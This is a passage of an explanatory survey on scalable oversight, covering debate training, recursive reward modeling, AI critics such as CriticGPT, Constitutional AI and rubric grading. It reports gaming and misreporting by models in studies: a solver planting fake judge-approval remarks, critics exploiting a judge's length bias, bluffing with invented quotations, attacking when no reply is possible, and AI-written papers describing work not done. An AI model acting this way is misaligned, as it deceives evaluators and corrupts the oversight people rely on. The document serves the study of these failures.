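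In most of these studies, researchers prompted existing models to debate and measured the judge's accuracy. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models, which makes the judge's task much harder because training rewards a model every time it misleads the judge, something a prompted model might do only by chance.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on QuALITY questions with two possible answers. Each debater defended the wrong answer half the time. After training, judges were right 4 percentage points more often, even though nobody had told the debaters during training which answers were right. Training consultants to be persuasive brought no such improvement. According to Recchia and colleagues, the strongest baseline was a judge who read a separate case for each answer,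 which suggests that reading both sides gives some of the benefit without a debate.

Because the researchers assigned the answers, this experiment could show only that models became more informative advocates. Users need models that give better answers, and Google DeepMind tested for this in August 2026.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the judgments that people supply in RLHF. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve problems like those in a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained was slightly worse than the judge at first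 but soon overtook it.

The debate had three steps:

1. Alice, the solver, wrote a solution.
2. Bob, the critic, read it and wrote a critique.
3. The judge read both and decided eight separate times whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob got the rest. If six verdicts out of eight favored Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

One network played both roles with different prompts, and training improved its performance in both. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version, which rewarded correct answers directly and gave a rough upper limit.

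To measure how well the judge was doing, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ac - bd}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+d)(b+c)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d are the numbers of wrong answers that it rejects and accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A judge who accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones scores 0.69. If Alice then learns to write more convincingly, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Her average reward would rise from 0.69 to 0.92, while the judge's coefficient would fall from 0.69 to 0.29.

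In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge got worse, and the accuracy of her answers peaked and then declined. Her solutions began to include remarks written as if by the judge or a critic who had already approved the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated Alice's steps.

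With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the true ones:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Two percentage points is a small gain, and the researchers cared more that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer could not tell when the baseline's accuracy had started to decline, and might train far past the best point. The difference in peaks is also less certain than the statistics suggest, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The researchers did three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run with the true rewards.

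### Critics who exploit the judge

Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favored long text. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about the study on Google DeepMind's alignment blog. The researchers solved the problem by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They still thought that debate training without such restrictions would probably lead to exploitation of the judge by default. A short limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

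Even with the limit, Bob often raised trivial objections, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers had prompted Bob to confirm correct solutions. He frequently did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward depended only on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. Prompting him to attack every solution instead led to the same behavior.

Training on the reward also overcame worse instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice made careless leaps at first, but training brought accuracy back to nearly its usual peak. The researchers acknowledged that this was a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one only given a bad instruction.

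Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. Bob now bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply nearly restored the accuracy debate had achieved with the normal judge, although a reply had made no difference with that judge. Rebuttals may therefore be useful mainly to judges that cannot check the critic's claims.

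The researchers tried simpler remedies, which failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, as people do in RLHF, Alice learned to exploit it faster than when it judged one solution at a time. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and performance then fell quickly. Debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary tests, so the researchers concluded that Bob had to learn alongside Alice.

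They also froze Alice's solutions and trained Bob with the correct answers to see whether he could do better. He learned to recognize wrong solutions fairly well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent, or its verdicts too hard to change. A better critic alone might therefore not match the results of training on correct answers.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accepted that Bob, the critic, might be dishonest, because users would receive only Alice's first answer. They argued that Bob is useful as long as Alice learns to write solutions that survive the strongest attack. But if Bob can defeat good solutions with empty objections, Alice has little incentive to improve them.

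### Better answers from a worse judge

In an earlier experiment, Wells, Velja and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, 2026). The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As in the DeepMind study, debate produced more accurate answers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers.

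But in the longer of their two debate formats, the judge became much worse after the first 50 steps of training. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic spoke twice in this format, and it learned to agree with the solver at first, then call the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this development but did not prevent it.

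The answers kept improving because the training algorithm, like DeepSeek's, scored each attempt against others at the same problem, so a correct solution only had to lose to the critic less often than a wrong one. Training can work with such a judge for a while, but the signal disappears if the critic learns to defeat correct and wrong solutions equally often.

The DeepMind team attributed the difference partly to the mathematics problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in the earlier study, so the researchers had limited its hidden reasoning to leave room for improvement. In the DeepMind study, both solving and criticizing still had to be learned. The critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment, so speaking last alone cannot explain why only one judge broke down. The word limit is a more likely cause, since DeepMind's critic also dominated until the researchers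 imposed it. The two studies largely agree on this point, although Wells and colleagues reported only one run of each version.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training with less compute by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy on some tasks, and adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further benefit. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, by contrast, fixed critics did not help. Best-of-N selection chooses from what a model already writes, so it cannot produce a solver that has gradually learned to get past a fixed critic. The 2026 paper's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

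Training has been less successful with the prover-estimator protocol, which its designers proposed as a partial answer to obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) reported that their models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information. These models had only about one billion parameters, so the failure may be due more to the models' limited ability than to a flaw in the protocol.

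### Judges with beliefs and biases

A judge has little reason to prefer one answer to a mathematics problem before the debate starts, but people do have such preferences on many questions that matter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people to test whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs. The debates were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

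Each participant in the debate group chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come from people becoming less sure of their mistakes. Its final accuracy was about 8 points above guessing, which would still be a noisy signal for training a model.

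Accuracy improved more when the researchers pooled individual judges' verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

The results for AI judges varied by model. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The researchers also told some models to hold false beliefs about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy by about 10 points but made the misinformed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate.

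The contrast between people and models is therefore less clear than the paper's title suggests. Several of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little left to correct. A model that keeps a belief stated in its instructions may also just be following them, whereas a person who ignores good evidence is making a mistake. The results for the small models are more worrying, since they had plenty of room to improve but did not learn from the debates.

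Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can sway people when the evidence stays the same. Two models argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a particular bias by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies or returning to points made early on. They analyzed the verdicts of 369 people, who each judged one debate.

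The manipulation shifted verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical attempts at manipulation might work less well. They had also told the models to use these techniques, so the experiment does not show that models would learn them through training.

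People who noticed which side was biased chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only 30% noticed. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that speaking order matters. However, there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so those two mysteries may just have been easier. Average accuracy across the two orders was 52%, hardly better than guessing, even leaving bias aside.

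The manipulation worked for whichever side used it, so it does not necessarily favor the dishonest debater. If both debaters use the same tricks, the effects may roughly cancel. The tricks matter most when the honest debater refuses to use them, or when a false case gains more from length and jargon than a true one. The study did not establish whether either condition holds.

### Why the results disagree

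Much of the disagreement depends on whether a debater can give the judge useful evidence that the judge can check. In the QuALITY experiments this could be a quotation, and in the programming tasks an input that makes the program fail. A judge who cannot check the argument has to rely on its tone, its length or the speaker's apparent confidence, all of which a debater can learn to produce. That would explain why debate helped some of Elasky's judges but not others, and why it gave Jiang's judges no advantage on questions beyond their knowledge.

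The choice of measure explains some of the remaining differences between the studies' results. Wells's experiment looks like a failure if judged only by the judge's accuracy, but a success if judged only by the solver's answers. The early studies measured only the judge's accuracy. The solver's accuracy matters more for a model that will answer without a debate, but the judge's low accuracy is a warning of what longer training might do.

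Neither explanation settles whether debate would work on the tasks it was proposed for. DeepMind had the correct answers, so it could see that its judge was failing and that a word limit fixed the problem. A team training a model on research plans or policy advice would have to choose the debate rules without correct answers to check against. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggested that future experiments train with weaker debaters and judges and use a stronger model's verdicts in place of correct answers. This would let researchers test debate on such tasks now, but it would not work for the strongest existing model, because no stronger model could supply the verdicts.

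## Recursive reward modeling and AI critics

Debate helps a judge by having two models argue against each other, while recursive reward modeling gives the judge assistants, which are models trained on simpler tasks. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling in November 2018 and described it as a form of iterated amplification. In the amplification experiments, the model learned to copy answers that a person had put together with its help. In recursive reward modeling, the person and the assistants only judge the model's answers, so the model can find answers that they could not have produced themselves.

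Leike and colleagues described their paper as a research direction and warned that it was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. The research was meant to show whether reward modeling could be scaled up at all. They considered only one agent working for one user, and left aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to combine the preferences of different people.

### Two assumptions and five challenges

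The proposal assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. If it can, reward modeling might deal with many safety problems at once, such as agents that resist being switched off or cheat when nobody is watching. Users don't want agents to do these things, so an accurate model of their wishes would penalize that behavior. Leike and colleagues pointed out that if some acceptable behavior exists, a suitable reward function must exist too, such as one that rewards the agent whenever everything it has done so far is acceptable. But this doesn't show that a network could learn such a function from a realistic amount of feedback.

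The other assumption is that evaluating is often easier than doing. Ordinary reward modeling depends on this to train agents to do things that people can't do themselves. The recursion also depends on it, because the assistants' work has to be simpler than the work they help to judge.

Leike and colleagues expected five main challenges:

| Challenge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford enough judgments to teach a complicated goal |
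| Feedback distribution | The agent reaches situations unlike any that people have judged |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward model or interferes with the process that calculates the reward |
| Unacceptable outcomes | The agent does something that must not happen even once, such as cooking with a poisonous ingredient |
| Reward-result gap | The reward model is right, but the trained agent still behaves differently, perhaps because it explored too little |

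"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes reward hacking as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach, and uses the frozen Atari reward model as an example. A more accurate reward model would fix such errors, but it would not stop an agent from interfering with the reward itself. For example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario World, so an agent could in theory use this to raise its own score. Preventing this kind of interference requires secure software.

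All five challenges arise in ordinary reward modeling, and each new level of the recursion can run into them again.

### A fantasy novel in two levels

The user trains a first agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modeling. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. An agent might help by summarizing a lot of material, looking up background information, interpreting the next agent's internal workings or solving a smaller problem that the user has separated out. The agents could also be copies of one model, trained together.

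Leike and colleagues imagined training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading a 100,000-word novel takes a person almost seven hours at 250 words a minute, and training might require thousands of judgments. At the first level, the user therefore trains assistants to summarize the plot, describe how the characters develop, check the spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, and each involves far less writing than a novel.

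At the second level, the writing agent produces two novels. The assistants report on both, and the user reads the reports and picks the better one. If the reports on each novel run to 2,000 words, reading them takes eight minutes per novel. A reward model learns from these choices, and the writing agent trains on the reward model's output.

The first level is harder than it looks, because checking a plot summary requires knowing the plot. The user could read some novels in full, or add a lower level where assistants summarize single chapters, much as Wu and colleagues did to summarize whole books.

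The assistants' reports also have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, the writing agent may learn to copy passages from good novels, because this would improve the reports on its prose. Leike and colleagues hoped the method could help here too, with one agent proposing how to divide an evaluation and another pointing out what the division leaves out.

They compared the arrangement to a company in which managers only evaluate the people below them, with help from other teams, and are themselves evaluated on how their teams perform. Such a company can do work that no single person in it could do or even assess quickly. The comparison assumes all the employees are very good at their jobs.

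### The induction argument

Leike and colleagues compared their argument for why the agents would be aligned to a mathematical proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a statement is true for the number 1, and that if it is true for any number, it is also true for the next. In their argument, A₁ is aligned because the user can judge its work unaided. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂ correctly, so A₂ is aligned too, and the same reasoning applies to every later agent.

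The argument works only if reward modeling produces aligned agents when the judgments are good, and if errors don't build up from one level to the next. The paper left the second condition as an open question. A simplified formula shows how much depends on it:

$$e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon$$

Here e is the share of wrong judgments at level k, ε is the share of new mistakes that each level adds, and c measures how strongly one level's mistakes affect the next. Suppose ε is 2%. If c is 0.5, the share of wrong judgments never exceeds 4%. If c is 1, the share reaches 20% after ten levels. If c is 1.5, it passes 40% after six.

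To keep errors from growing, Leike and colleagues suggested using several agents at each level, or training agents to find and correct mistakes. Nobody has measured c for a realistic task. Discouragingly, mistakes at the lower levels of the book summaries carried over into the higher ones.

The paper also describes the method in the terms that Irving and colleagues had used for debate. Ordinary reward modeling resembles asking whether some x satisfies a condition that the user can check. With one assistant, the question becomes

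$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

In words, the question is whether there is a piece of work x that passes the user's check φ whatever the assistant says about it, y. The assistant does its job well if it points out the most damaging fact about the work. Critics do this, unlike spelling checkers and summarizers, and the main experiments that followed trained models as critics.

### Critics for summaries

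Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he co-wrote the papers on two of these experiments. For the first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to find faults in summaries. Labelers wrote questions about more than 2,000 short passages. Each question was a request for a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The labelers also wrote example answers and critiques for the models to imitate. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

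Labelers who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone, whether the summaries were written by models, by people writing normally, or by people trying to mislead. The researchers knew which flaw the writer had planted in each misleading summary, and labelers with critiques found it 50% more often. This second result is more convincing because labelers could have lengthened their lists by accepting trivial complaints, but that would not have helped them find a particular planted flaw.

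Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write the summaries and to criticize them, so that the critic would have whatever information the writer had about its mistakes. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but they were also better at criticizing their own summaries. If that trend continued, critics could keep pace with the models they check.

The researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could point out the flaw. Less encouragingly, they found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew. A large model may therefore recognize a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it, so the evaluator has to trust the model's judgment. The critic in Google DeepMind's debate experiment had a similar weakness.

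### Sandwiching

To test whether a model's help improves people's judgments, researchers need a task that those people find hard but that someone else can check. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a design that became known as sandwiching. Non-experts try to get good answers from a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model then check the results.

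The 2022 study by Bowman's group was an early test of this design. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, and questions about passages they had too little time to read. The model's help improved their answers, though perhaps largely because they deferred to it when they didn't know the answer. The study did not test recursion, because Bowman's group used an existing model and did not train it on the participants' answers.

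### CriticGPT

In OpenAI's second experiment, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues on the Superalignment team trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Nearly all their examples were real work, taken from the data OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT.

Training a critic on ordinary code is hard because evaluators may not notice when it misses a bug. The researchers therefore asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also tried to insert bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF recipe, with a reward model and PPO.

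For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same code without help. They came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries.

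In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with the name of that folder. CriticGPT pointed out that this was insecure, because files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass the check.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more invented ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

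$$r + \lambda n$$

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.4 with five. At λ = 0.1 the shorter one wins, 2.2 to 1.9. At λ = 0.3 the longer one wins, 2.9 to 2.6. No setting removes the invented bugs without also losing some real ones.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques filtered out some of the bugs it had invented. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's alone, contained fewer invented ones, and were more thorough than those of contractors working without help. But an evaluator who believes an invented bug may reject good code that they would otherwise have approved.

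A contractor had already caught the natural mistakes in the test, so the 63% figure is weak evidence about how well CriticGPT finds bugs that people miss. But CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. Some of the judgments that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT were therefore wrong.

When OpenAI announced the work in June 2024, it said it was beginning to integrate similar critics into its labeling process. It has since published little about how much its labelers use them.

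### One level deep

In OpenAI's experiments, people trained a critic, which then helped people evaluate something else. The researchers did not train a stronger model on those assisted judgments and use it to help with a harder task. The people who ranked CriticGPT's critiques had no second critic to help them. The work on summarizing books had more levels, but the task at every level was summarization.

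Adding more levels of recursion would make the results difficult to measure. McAleese and colleagues could count the bugs their critic missed because contractors had planted them. They found that critics trained without planted bugs were worse, partly because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of. At a second or third level, a critic would ideally point out flaws that no unaided person could have planted or confirmed, so researchers would have no list to check it against. The experiments therefore cannot show whether errors accumulate across levels.

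### Can anyone judge research?

The paper's other example was an agent that does experiments and writes an academic paper. Leike and colleagues wanted to train a second agent to review it, checking whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper was clear, novel and interesting. They argued that writing an excellent paper takes great expertise and hard work, but judging one is often much easier, and peer reviewers do it routinely.

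Recent evidence makes this look doubtful for at least one part of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

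At first, the researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only revised scores in which a researcher had strong confidence. For the final test, they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answers in these clearest cases 77% of the time, but agreement on a typical pair was much lower.

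The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices in 60% of the pairs. This was only just better than chance, since random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. All the other models scored within that range, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5. The models tended to favor whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Some also changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

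A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or help to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Peer reviewers usually take much longer, and they judge finished work with results, as in the 2018 example. A proposal is harder to judge because its value depends partly on how the experiments turn out, which the researchers often disagreed about.

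Inc. Russia described a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine, judged the 135 resulting papers. About 114 failed its check for scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the system had not done. Some gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. Of the 21 papers that passed, 11 were GPT-6 Astra's own. Human scientists agreed with its conclusions on scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases. A model can compare a paper with its logs fairly mechanically, but it has no such record to check when judging whether the work is good.

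Models are better at some parts of research than at choosing between proposals. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same result, though the estimate is imprecise. Each problem came with a score that showed whether an experiment had helped. Without a score, models also struggle to produce good research ideas. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked models for proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

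Evaluating research may therefore still be easier than doing it, but the recursion also requires people to evaluate it well enough to train a reviewer. The contractors who judged Atari clips in 2017 needed three to five seconds per comparison. The schedule for TASTE comes to about 90 hours of researchers' time for 92 usable comparisons, or roughly an hour each, and other experts would still disagree with almost a quarter of them.

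## AI feedback and automated research compared with the original proposals

AI laboratories now use models to label training data, grade answers, review newer models and do some alignment research. In each case, a model helps supervise other models, which was also the idea behind amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. The resemblance is closer when the models help people judge work they could not judge alone, when each generation of models can help people supervise the next, and when the models' verdicts trace back to human judgment.

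| | Reach | Repetition | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The model answers smaller questions | Each improved model helps with harder questions | A person splits the question and combines the answers |
| Debate | An opponent points out flaws | Both debaters improve together, but the judge need not | A person picks the winner |
| Recursive reward modeling | Assistants report on the work | Each trained agent helps to evaluate the next | A person makes the final comparison |

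A method that doesn't reach beyond what people can judge unaided adds nothing on tasks that are too hard for them. It also has to be repeated with newer models as assistants, because it stops working once models improve beyond the first assistants. If people don't keep final authority, a model's mistakes can become the standard for the next model.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote about ten principles in plain language, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them. They began with a model that they had trained through RLHF only to be helpful, so it usually went along with harmful requests. The first stage had four steps:

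1. The model answered a prompt that crowd workers had written to provoke bad behavior.
2. It criticized its own answer in light of one of the principles.
3. It rewrote the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 could repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites.

In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then critiqued its answer, noting that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal, and rewrote the answer to advise against it.

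The second stage worked like RLHF, except that a model compared the answers to harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the comparing model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons about helpfulness, then used it to train the fine-tuned model further.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. Part of this advantage reflects a change of goal. Crowd workers had earlier rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, but Anthropic now wanted the assistant to engage and explain its objections. The workers who compared the finished models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which put the older models at a disadvantage.

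Constitutional AI did not extend what people could judge. Before training, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better answer in 438 pairs. Models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the researchers had written the pairs and knew the right choices, and crowd workers could evaluate the finished assistant. Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision might work for more capable systems if the supervisor kept pace in ability and stayed aligned. Constitutional AI assumes these two conditions, which amplification and recursive reward modeling were meant to bring about.

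Constitutional AI has a stronger claim to human authority. Bai and colleagues pointed out that the reward in ordinary RLHF also comes from a model, and that nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize their overall effect. Constitutional AI's ten principles are few enough for anyone to read. However, a person decides every label in RLHF, whereas in Constitutional AI a model decides what counts as "harmful" in each case, and nobody has to check its decision.

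### Model labels in place of human ones

Constitutional AI is one form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes RLAIF as a substitution:

$$P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with the probability that a model does, and the rest of the training can stay the same. Model labels are much cheaper, but collecting more of them doesn't remove the labeling model's bias. Suppose people would prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and the labeling model only 40%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on human labels would score the shorter answer about 0.41 higher than the longer one. A reward model trained on the labeling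 model's preferences would score it about 0.41 lower, and using a hundred times as many labels would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The substitution works well on ordinary tasks. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods performed about equally well at summarizing and at helpful and harmless dialogue. RLAIF beat ordinary fine-tuning even when the labeling model was the same size as the policy, and even when it was the same checkpoint the policy started from. A model can therefore use its own judgments to improve its answers, presumably because it can recognize a good answer more reliably than it can write one.

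That result is a small-scale example of repetition, but only on tasks that people can judge. One remedy for biased labels is to combine many of them with a few careful human ones, and the statistical review cites proofs that this can recover human preferences under certain conditions. But it requires some correct human labels, which don't exist for tasks beyond human judgment.

Anthropic has called Constitutional AI a "successful example" of scalable oversight. This is fair in the term's original 2016 sense, because RLAIF makes each judgment quick and inexpensive. RLAIF helps much less with work that people can't judge no matter how much time they have.

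### The constitution of 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasons behind the behavior Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules for only a few high-stakes cases. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write data that Anthropic can use to train later versions of Claude, including conversations where the document might apply, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers.

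This comes closer to repetition than the 2022 experiment did, because one generation's rankings help shape the next. Unlike amplification, it still has no step that makes the ranking model better than it already is. If a Claude model misunderstands a passage of the constitution, its rankings will reflect that misunderstanding, and a later model may learn it.

Authority is harder to assess. Anthropic treats the constitution as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and the document's two lead authors are people. But "several Claude models" are also listed as authors, and Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for feedback on drafts. Askell and colleagues also chose to rely more on good judgment than on rules, and conceded that this makes behavior harder to predict and evaluate. It makes the rankings harder to evaluate too. A reader can check fairly easily whether a ranking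 follows a rule against toxic language, but two careful readers might disagree about which of two answers shows more practical wisdom.

The constitution also gives priority to human oversight, because training is imperfect and people may need to find and correct a model's flawed values. This priority addresses whether a model will accept correction. People still have to notice that something needs correcting, which the three proposals were supposed to help them do.

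### Grading by rubric

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, yet a good answer has features that someone can list in advance. In rubric-based training, a person or a model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and a grading model decides which of them an answer meets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond verifiable tasks, using the same model judges that developers had built for cheap preference labels and evaluations. A typical reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

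$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here g is 1 if answer y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of that criterion. For example, if a user asks about a cough that won't go away, the rubric might give 5 points for listing the signs that call for urgent care, 3 for not recommending antibiotics without an examination, and 2 for asking how long the cough has lasted. An answer that meets only the last two criteria earns 5 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.5.

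Rubrics split a judgment into smaller ones, much as amplification splits a question. A doctor can write the criteria once, and a developer with no medical training can then use them to score thousands of answers. The doctor still has to know what matters, because the policy isn't penalized for a mistake that no criterion covers, as with the assistants who never check a novel for plagiarism. The policy might also learn to satisfy the grader with a mention of the urgent signs so brief that most patients would overlook it.

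In rubric grading, how much authority people keep depends on who writes the rubric. If an expert writes it, the model only applies it. If one model writes it and another applies it, people have at most chosen the instructions for both, and the method becomes RLAIF with more detailed labels.

### Earlier models as reviewers of later ones

Developers also use models to help decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic described an alignment assessment in September 2026 that produced tens of thousands of test transcripts. Experts read hundreds of them, and models did much of the remaining review. No team could have read them all, so the models allowed people to cover more, mainly by saving them time.

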